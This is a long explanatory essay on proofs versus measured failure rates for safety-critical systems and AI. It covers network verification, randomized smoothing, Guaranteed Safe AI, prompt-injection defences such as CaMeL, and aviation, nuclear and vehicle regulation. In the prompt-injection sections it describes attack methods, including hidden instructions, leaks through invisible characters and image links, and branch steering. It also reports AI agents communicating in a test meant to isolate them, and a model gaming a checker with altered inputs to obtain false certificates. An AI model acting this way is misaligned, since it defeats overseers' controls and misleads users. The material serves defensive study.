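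Some of these guarantees also depend on the operational profile. One assumption in the survey is that the data a system receives in use follow the same pattern as the data used to train and calibrate it. A guarantee that depends on this assumption fails in the same circumstances as a measured failure rate, such as when a car trained in sunshine drives in snow.

The system itself can also violate an assumption behind the guarantee. In July 2026, AI agents communicated with one another during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated. Even a valid proof that assumed their isolation would not have applied to them.

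### Accidents in which no part fails

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that safety and reliability are different properties, and that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. She therefore thinks that neither a low failure rate for each component nor a proof that each one meets its specification gives much protection against accidents.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England, in which a computer controlled the supply of catalyst and the flow of cooling water. The computer's specification required it to respond to any fault by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it responded as specified. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling, so the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into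 the air.

A tester who checked the computer against its specification would have recorded a success. Even a proof that the computer always freezes the controls when it receives a fault signal would not have prevented the accident, because the danger came from a minor alarm occurring at an unlucky moment.

People who rely on measured rates can reply that this is an argument against counting the wrong thing. If they count chemical releases from the whole plant, the accident is recorded whatever caused it. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a failure in any case, since they judge a system by the function it should perform. This answers the objection in principle, but such combinations can be too rare to observe in time. Suppose the reactor is vulnerable for five minutes a day and a minor alarm comes once a month, at a random moment. An alarm would then fall in the dangerous period about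 once every 288 months, or 24 years. A company that ran a single reactor for a year would probably not see the two coincide.

Supporters of design guarantees can similarly reply that the guarantee should cover the whole plant, just as Jackson states the guarantee for a radiotherapy machine in terms of the patient's dose. An engineer who tried to prove that the reactor never overheats would have found that the proof fails when an alarm arrives just after the catalyst is added, but only if her model included the chemistry as well as the computer, and somebody had identified overheating as the harm to prevent.

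Engineers can find such cases with Leveson's method, STPA. They go through each command a controller can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Withholding the command to increase cooling after the catalyst has gone in is an obvious danger. The engineers can then forbid that combination in the specification, or add an interlock that increases the water flow whatever the computer does.

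This makes Leveson's objection less damaging to design guarantees than it seems, since her method supplies the list of harms that they need. It does not supply a failure rate, and she distrusts the figures that engineers attach to such analyses, with some reason, given the unexplained 10⁻¹¹ in the Therac-25's analysis. But a regulator deciding whether the reactor may operate also needs some idea of how many dangerous combinations the engineers missed. The best evidence on that comes from incidents and near misses at similar plants, if they were recorded.

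## Whether AI models can be given guarantees, or only the systems around them

An engineer who lists a reactor's dangerous commands can turn each one into a rule about catalyst and water flow. A learned model lacks this kind of specification because nobody can write a rule that identifies every pedestrian from pixel values or every harmful answer from its words.

This leaves little on which to base a proof. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that the neurons in a network lack the clear meaning that variables have in an ordinary program. They also think a learned model for a real-world task is unlikely to be fault-free, because its failures are too easy to find. Arguments that depend on the probability of a model being fault-free are of no use if that probability is practically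 zero.

Some researchers try to prove narrower claims about the model. Others accept that the model will make mistakes and limit their effects.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

If a network labels a photograph "pedestrian", it should give the same label to any almost identical photograph. This useful property doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. Attackers can often change a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to notice.

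Suppose a tiny network looks at two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.4)

score = h₁ − 0.35 × h₂

A positive score means "pedestrian", and here the score is 0.26. An engineer wants to prove that it stays positive if each pixel changes by up to 0.1. Both h₁ and h₂ then lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so the score is at least 0.2 − 0.35 × 0.6 = −0.01. This limit is slightly too low to prove the result, but it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which no single image produces. If she splits the range of x₁ at 0.6 and repeats the calculation for each half, the lower limits are 0.025 and 0.09. Both are positive, so pixel changes of up to 0.1 cannot change the label.

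Exact methods keep splitting the problem into pieces until they prove the property or find a counterexample, but in a large network the number of pieces can become unmanageable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the values that neurons pass on.

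Researchers now try verification tools on much larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an annual contest between such tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Teams entered at least four of the seven ranked tools in the contest's problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters and more than 13 million activations. Entry doesn't show that a tool solved the problems, and how much a tool can prove also depends on how far the input may change. The largest open language models have about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Kaulen and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

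### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size, because it never looks inside. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this majority label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

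radius = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts all the noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the network's boundary between two labels lies directly across the path of that shift. Even then, a change of size 1 would leave about 63% of the copies with the original label. At size 1.16, the share falls to 50%, and the majority label could change.

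A radius of 1.16 covers an attack that changes a thousand pixels by about 9 brightness levels out of 255, or by less than one level if the change is spread over every value in a 224 by 224 colour image. A pedestrian who turns her head changes the image far more. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so a network that mislabels her may continue to do so.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. Applying the theorem to a particular image therefore requires a statistical claim, even though the theorem itself is proven. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.997, and the radius is about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would be about 2. A radius of 3 would take about 3 billion copies of a single image, all with the same label.

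More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. The table gives the 2019 results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Radius | Images labelled correctly, with a guarantee at this radius | Images labelled correctly, with no guarantee required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised the 49% to 71% by using another model to remove the noise before the image reaches the classifier.

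### Guaranteed Safe AI

People want much more from a general-purpose model than stable labels. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to guarantee that an AI system will not cause unacceptable harm. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
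- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so people don't need to understand how the AI system works internally. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for the most capable systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

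Their guarantees may be probabilistic. In a simple example they give, the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A system that provably meets its specification within the model will then meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is only 37% for 10,000 steps, even if the proof is perfect.

The specification may be even harder to write, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead specify something measurable, such as the number of reported injuries, but a capable system might then reduce reports without preventing injuries.

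Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols, while the most serious threats, such as a newly designed virus, involve things like the human body that nobody can model precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, replying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible.

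The last reply is the weakest, because an attacker has to predict only the one course of events their plan relies on, while a safety guarantee has to cover every course that leads to harm. Even if a system predicts events well, people might not be able to turn its knowledge into a model they can check.

By late 2026 the three components have advanced very unevenly. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over writing proofs, and it now does so for ordinary software, as Claude's proofs for 123 libraries show. World models and specifications are convincing mainly in narrow domains. The proposal's examples of easier tasks include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee would hold whatever model sent the orders, because it is about the synthesiser.

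### An assistant that drafts emails but cannot send them

Language models need outside limits of this kind because they do not reliably separate instructions from other text. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model predicts the next piece of text, wherever the earlier text came from. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read. A job applicant, for example, might add invisible text to a CV telling the model to approve it. David C thinks developers may never fully prevent such attacks, and advises them to limit the system's actions through safeguards that do not use a language model.

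Suppose a firm of financial advisers has an AI assistant that reads client records and incoming emails and drafts replies. It can save text to a drafts folder, but it has no account on the mail server and no other connection to the internet. An attacker sends the firm an email with a hidden instruction to forward every client record to her. The email may fool the model completely, but the assistant can't send anything, however she words the attack and whichever model the firm uses.

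The attacker may still get the data with an employee's unwitting help. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that an assistant could encode sensitive information in invisible characters. The employee would see only a polite reply and send it. The draft could also contain an image stored on the attacker's website, with an account number in the image's web address. If the employee's email program loads the image, the attacker receives the number before the employee sends the draft.

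The firm can close more of these routes. Its ordinary software could identify the client, give the assistant only that client's record, fill in the recipient's address, and remove everything from the draft except plain, visible text without links.

| Leak | The assistant cannot send | It also sees only one record and writes plain text to a fixed recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails records to an attacker | Impossible | Impossible |
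| An image in the draft carries data out when an employee opens it | Possible | Impossible |
| An employee sends a draft that contains another client's details | Possible | Impossible |
| An employee sends the client a confidential note from the client's own record | Possible | Possible |

"Impossible" is accurate only if the mail server, the permissions and the text filter all work and the software has identified the right client. For the last row, the firm has to rely on measured failure rates. If 1 draft in 500 contains a confidential note and employees catch nine out of ten of these, 1 email in 5,000 will leak one. The tighter design also makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer answer a question about a married couple who have separate records.

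### CaMeL

Many people want an assistant that can send the email too. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the user's instructions apart from everything the assistant reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks the assistant to look up Bob's address in her latest email and remind him that they are meeting the next day:

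1. A "privileged" model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the email but cannot use any tools.
3. The software labels the address as coming from an untrusted source.
4. Before sending, it checks a rule that allows known recipients and asks the user about any others.

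An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the program was complete before either model read the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. An earlier design by Willison had that weakness, which CaMeL's labels and rules are meant to correct.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling emails and making bank payments. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of them. Debenedetti and colleagues reported 77% for CaMeL and 84% for an undefended assistant in a revised version of their paper. Willison considers a defence of this kind much better than a filter that catches 99% of attacks, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

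*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) credits CaMeL with fully protecting both the sequence of actions and the flow of data when the tools themselves are trustworthy. But some attacks remain possible. If a user asks CaMeL to send today's schedule to her boss, a malicious calendar entry can change what the email says. Tallam and Miller describe a program that takes a secret number and repeats a harmless web request that many times, so anyone who can see the website's log can learn the number.

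The labels can also miss information revealed when a program skips an instruction. Suppose a variable starts as "no", and the program changes it to "yes" if a client is in debt. If the client is not in debt, the program skips that instruction and the variable gets no label, although its value reveals that the client has no debts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this kind of gap in CaMeL's tracking. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, want a machine-checked proof that CaMeL's software enforces its rules.

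*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an assistant disconnects a computer from the network. The tool turns the assistant's program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and looks for one that disconnects a computer without approval. If the tool finds such a path, it sends the path back to the privileged model, which can try to repair the program. Because of how the tool simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

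CaMeL is much harder to apply to an assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the privileged model has to plan for screens it will never see. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that such plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

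It also left a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If a plan includes an instruction to close any cookie notice, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one, and the assistant will click on it and go to the attacker's website. The guarantee still holds, because every step is in the plan. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about data, which are hard to write for clicks because the same click can close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

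### A value that the model cannot write

A similar separation can protect a result that a model reports. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, June 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a design and ordinary software determines whether it obeys the laws of physics.

In one test they asked a model to confirm that two orbiting objects, with masses 36 and 29 times that of the Sun, have a "chirp mass" of 50. This quantity, which astronomers use to describe gravitational waves, is

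(m₁ × m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

These masses give 28.1, so the model should refuse. In the weaker version of the system, the model gave the checking software both the masses and the claimed result. In 10 of 15 trials, the model obtained a false certificate by submitting different masses, for which the software correctly calculated 50.

In the stronger version, the software takes the masses from the user's request and calculates the result itself, so the model can change neither. Vyas and Stoev ran 80 trials with impossible requests, using two models and five scientific fields. They saw no false certificates, including in the trials where they deliberately put a fault in the software.

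They chose not to report a p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. They said it would "mischaracterize a by-construction guarantee as a statistical one". They treat the 80 trials as a check that they built the system correctly.

That is the right way to describe the design. If it gives the model no way to write the value, running more trials doesn't change that. But the trials are evidence about whether the trusted base actually keeps the model from writing it. 80 trials without a false certificate show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of false certificates under those conditions is below about 3.7%. A stronger claim requires inspecting the code, including the part that reads the masses from the request.

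Even with the restriction, the system produced more valid designs than the model on its own. For 50 physically possible requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 26 valid designs by itself and 44 with the software, which reported the errors in each failed attempt back to the model. A weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced 33 with the software. Vyas and Stoev wrote all the requests themselves, and their employer funded the work. They acknowledge that a simple program with no language model can solve some of the problems, and that a certificate is only as good as the equations behind it.

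### Legal research tools

Lawyers who ask a language model for precedents sometimes get cases that do not exist. A research tool can rule this out by looking up every citation in a database of court decisions and removing any it cannot find. It can also copy quotations directly from the database, so that the model cannot invent their wording.

These checks guarantee that a cited case exists, but they cannot guarantee that it supports the lawyer's point, because nobody has a precise specification of "supports". A real case may deal with a different question or come from a court whose decisions do not apply. It may also have been overruled, which the tool can detect only if the database records it.

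Vendors did not always make this distinction clear. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its Lexis+ AI tool. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several tools with 202 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

| Tool in 2024 | Accurate answers | Hallucinations |
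|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49% | 43% |

The remaining answers were incomplete, for example because the tool refused to answer. In one answer, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, so checking that it exists would not have caught the error. LexisNexis's claim about its links could have been literally true even though about one answer in six was misleading.

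The Stanford questions deliberately included some with false premises, so the percentages do not measure how often lawyers encountered errors in ordinary work. They also describe products that have since changed. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three other legal tools and ChatGPT with human lawyers. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. The legal tools averaged 76% for how well the cited sources supported their answers, and ChatGPT scored 70%. The specialised tools therefore did better on sources, but they could still make many errors that a database check would not remove.

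A law firm can measure that error itself. If its lawyers read 300 randomly chosen citations and find that every case supports the point it is cited for, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 citations fail to support their point. The firm would need to repeat the check after an update, or if it took on a different kind of case. The guarantee that the cited cases exist would need no new sample, as long as the look-up still worked.

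### What the restrictions cost

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much useful work it prevents and how much harm it avoids. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 7 fewer tasks in every 100 than an undefended assistant. Suppose each uncompleted task costs a company $5 in staff time, which averages 35 cents over all tasks. If a serious leak would cost $100,000, CaMeL saves money if it prevents more than one such leak per 286,000 tasks or so. A company whose assistant only reads public web pages and has no access to secrets might reasonably do without it.

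*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop in task completion under CaMeL modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. That is plausible for tasks that fail because the privileged model wrote a poor program. It is less plausible for requests such as "do whatever the client asks in this email", where the untrusted text has to determine the steps. A better model cannot help there, because CaMeL is designed to stop untrusted text from determining the steps.

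Asking the user to approve such steps restores some of the lost usefulness, but it makes the system's safety depend on the user's attention. Willison worries that users asked constantly for approval will start approving everything. Tallam and Miller suggest asking less often. An assistant could read a calendar freely, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file, and need much stronger approval to send an email or transfer money. Fewer requests should leave users more alert for the decisions that matter, but only a count of the bad requests they approve would show whether this approach works.

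## What safety regulators require

A company can decide for itself how often its AI assistant should ask for approval, but the maker of an airliner, a reactor or a power press has to follow safety rules that someone else wrote. Those rules specify which evidence of reliability counts.

### Civil aviation: a rate and a ban on single failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies aircraft system failures by how much harm they would do. Its rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires worse failures to be rarer. The accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives numerical probabilities for the classes.

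| Class | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few deaths | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They wanted fewer than one severe accident from system faults in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided 10⁻⁷ by 100, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.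 If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each just met the limit, its systems alone would cause severe accidents as often as all causes together did in the 1960s. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under these rules have had an acceptable record.

Under the ban on single failures, engineers must assume that any one part will fail during any flight and show that the aircraft survives. This applies however reliable the part has been, even to a valve with a measured failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour. The FAA also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so a second copy of a program doesn't count as protection against a fault in the first. The only exception to the ban is for failures that any experienced engineer would agree simply will not happen, and the guidance forbids using probabilities to decide which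 those are.

The limit on the calculated failure rate and the ban on single failures each make up for a weakness in the other. The calculated rate depends on failure data that the FAA considers imprecise, and on assumptions about independence that may be wrong. The ban on single failures needs no data, but it does not limit how often two independent parts fail together. The FAA adds that meeting the 10⁻⁹ figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

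The 2024 rule also restricts how manufacturers reach the figure. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if its main pump fails after its backup pump has failed unnoticed. If the backup has failed on 1 flight in 10 and the main pump fails once in 100 million hours, the product is 10⁻⁹. The rule still forbids this design, because on every tenth flight the aircraft would be one failure away from a crash. Hidden failures like this may be present at most one time in 1,000. The remaining failure must have a probability of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less, and the manufacturer must first show that adding more protection is impractical.

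### Software without a failure rate

Aviation rules set no failure rate for software. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, and it lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development, with more discipline where failure would do more harm. They usually follow the standard DO-178C. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes its statement that developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

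According to Rushby, the previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for Level A, which covers software that could cause a catastrophe. Level B had 65, Level C had 57 and Level D had 28. The extra objective at Level A concerns testing. Suppose a program applies the brakes if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. Level B requires one test in which the whole condition is true and one in which it is false. Level A also requires the tests to show that each half can change the result by itself, which takes three tests in total.

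Rushby asks how this extra testing could reduce the probability of failure from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, as the link between software levels and classes of harm seems to imply. The tests cannot measure a failure rate because they check the structure of the code and are not drawn from the operational profile. He suggests that the extra work makes the software more likely to be fault-free. This fits what certifiers seem to believe, but it does not establish the 10⁻⁹ figure.

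### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these requirements depend on someone first classifying each failure correctly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing underestimated the harm one failure could do.

The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when it was flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from either of two sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

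On the first aircraft to crash, operated by Lion Air, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a reading would trigger. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, repeated the assessment with pilots in a simulator and left the classification unchanged.

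The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so one faulty sensor was allowed to cause a failure classed as "major". According to accident-report findings reproduced by the aviation site AirInsight, "major" failures also did not require the detailed analyses that could have exposed such a weakness. Indonesian investigators concluded that reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements", given the assumptions about pilots, according to their report as quoted by Business Jet Traveler.

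A simple calculation shows how much depended on those assumptions. If 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows a "major" failure about 12 times a year. If one crew in ten then fails to recover, the fleet loses about one aircraft a year. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate probabilities for crew errors, so nobody had to estimate how often crews would fail to recover. Once the assessors accepted the assumption that pilots would cope, it was treated as certain.

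Neither an accurate failure rate for the sensor nor a proof of the software would have corrected the "major" classification. Daniels and Tudor point out that the MCAS software did what its requirements specified. The Indonesian investigators, whose findings the FAA (2022) reproduces, concluded that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect and inconsistent with that classification.

Boeing corrected MCAS mostly by changing its design. According to an FAA report quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, MCAS no longer relies on a single sensor. It also can't activate repeatedly as it did before, and its commands are small enough for the pilots to overcome with the control column. The FAA says that crews should never need the emergency procedure that the old design relied on. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can act in time,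 and to consider what happens if they don't. This should make misclassification less likely, but classification still depends on judgement.

### IEC 61508 and its safety integrity levels

Makers of chemical plants and many other industrial systems use IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much the function must reduce the risk. An annex also specifies what record of past use would qualify existing software for each level.

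| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour, if in continuous use | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

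These records come from applying the 3/n rule to the strict end of each range. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so for SIL 4 in continuous use, only a product with a very large number of copies in service could qualify.

For hardware, engineers calculate whether they meet the target. Suppose a shut-off valve gets stuck about once in a million hours, and nobody notices until the yearly test, 8,760 hours after the last one. A valve that sticks does so, on average, halfway between tests. The chance that it is stuck when needed is therefore about

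10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.0044

which is good enough for SIL 2. With two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow, independent failures would leave both stuck only about once in 40,000 demands. But if a tenth of failures affect both valves, perhaps because the same dirt clogs them, those alone leave both stuck about once in 2,300 demands. The pair reaches SIL 3, and a third identical valve would help very little. The standard also sets minimum levels of redundancy for some hardware, so a good calculated rate is not always sufficient.

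For software, the standard lists methods and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. At SIL 4, for example, it highly recommends both formal methods and testing with randomly drawn cases. A developer who follows the methods for SIL 3 may use the software in a SIL 3 function, whose hardware must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers disagree about whether following the methods also justifies claiming that failure rate for the software.

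Daniels and Tudor argue that a software failure rate is usually meaningless, because the chance of failure changes from one run to the next. They describe a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and fails the next time. The Boeing 787 had a similar fault in service. A counter in its generator controls would overflow after 248 days and could cut all the aircraft's alternating-current power. Day-long tests would not have revealed the fault, however many copies were tested. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power periodically to prevent the overflow.

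The counter shows that the choice of test matters, but it does not make a failure rate meaningless. If the software normally runs for months without a restart, a representative test has to run it for just as long without one. Bertolino and Strigini count a whole flight as one use for a similar reason. Long runs make testing slower, which is a practical reason for the standard to rely on methods.

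Daniels and Tudor prefer disciplined development and formal proof, and Tudor's company sells a formal proof tool. Their best evidence is itself a count of failures. In nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to meet its requirements. The 27,012 commercial jets they mention would fly a billion hours in about 12 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year. A billion hours without such a loss would put an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour on the rate of losses from all the software on an aircraft combined. This record is impressive support for the methods, but it took decades of use to accumulate and leaves out accidents caused by wrong requirements, including both 737 MAX crashes.

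### Nuclear power

British nuclear regulators expect the case for important software to have two "legs", and they do not accept good methods or test results alone. The first leg is "production excellence", meaning that the developer followed suitable standards at every stage. The second is independent checking of the finished software, which can include code analysis and statistical testing.

At Sizewell B, regulators accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands instead of one in 10,000, which cut the number of tests needed by a factor of ten. Supporting the stricter claim with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. Each test has to reproduce how temperatures, pressures and other readings change during an emergency, because the software reacts to the sequence of readings. Rushby considers representative testing feasible down to about one failure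 in 10,000, and notes that it has been used on a reactor protection system.

The regulators could accept the weaker claim partly because the plant's backup system contains no software, so a programming error cannot disable both systems.

Nuclear regulators have started to apply similar reasoning to AI. In a joint paper of September 2024, the British, Canadian and American regulators advised developers to consider what would happen if an AI component failed and how much it could do without human approval. They noted that existing nuclear standards do not cover all the ways AI differs from ordinary software. Because it is hard to assign a failure probability to an AI component, they relied on the design of the surrounding system to keep the component's failures from causing harm. This is far easier for a model that suggests when to inspect a pump than for one that decides when to shut down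 the reactor.

### Machinery

EU law requires a machine maker to first remove or reduce hazards through the design itself, then guard against those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. A maker that could enclose a blade may not leave it exposed and attach a warning label instead.

International standards recommend the same order, but EU law requires it. A manufacturer must meet the essential safety requirements before it can put the CE mark on a machine and sell it, and national authorities can take unsafe machines off the market. The order appears in the Machinery Directive of 2006 and in the Machinery Regulation that replaces it on 20 January 2027.

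Failure rates apply mainly at the second step. If opening a guard is supposed to stop the blade, the switch and its circuit must be reliable. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard that many manufacturers use, the highest grade of safety circuit must have between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If the designer eliminates the blade, no such figure is required.

The new regulation also covers machines that learn. Their control systems must not make them act outside a defined task and space, which limits their behaviour without anyone having to predict what they will learn. If a component uses machine learning to perform a safety function and its behaviour can change, the manufacturer must have an outside body assess it.

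### Automated driving

Road-vehicle standards separate broken components from poor performance. Salako and Muhammad say ISO 26262 addresses faults in electronics and software. Engineers grade each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it, and how easily people can control it. The last factor depends on an assumption about drivers, much as Boeing's classification depended on one about pilots. ISO 21448 covers cases in which nothing is broken but the system is not good enough, such as when its camera cannot see a pedestrian at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components.

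EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for approval of fully automated vehicles, based on European accident data. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles comes to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 30 miles per hour, more than three times the EU figure.

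To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour with 95% confidence from driving alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. At 30 miles per hour, that is 900 million miles, more than three times the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new vehicle therefore has to argue from the vehicle's design, simulations and shorter tests. The authorities also examine how the manufacturer manages safety. The vehicle must be able to stop itself safely after a serious failure.

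Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The first aim sets a stricter standard than a comparison with the average driver, but it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover. British courts have long used a similar standard to decide whether someone drove carelessly, but they apply it to one incident at a time.

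UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, turns the idea of a competent driver into formulas. If another vehicle cuts in visibly, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, measured as the other vehicle enters the lane, is longer than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². For a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. Testers can check individual cases on a track, but passing them does not show how often the car will crash in traffic.

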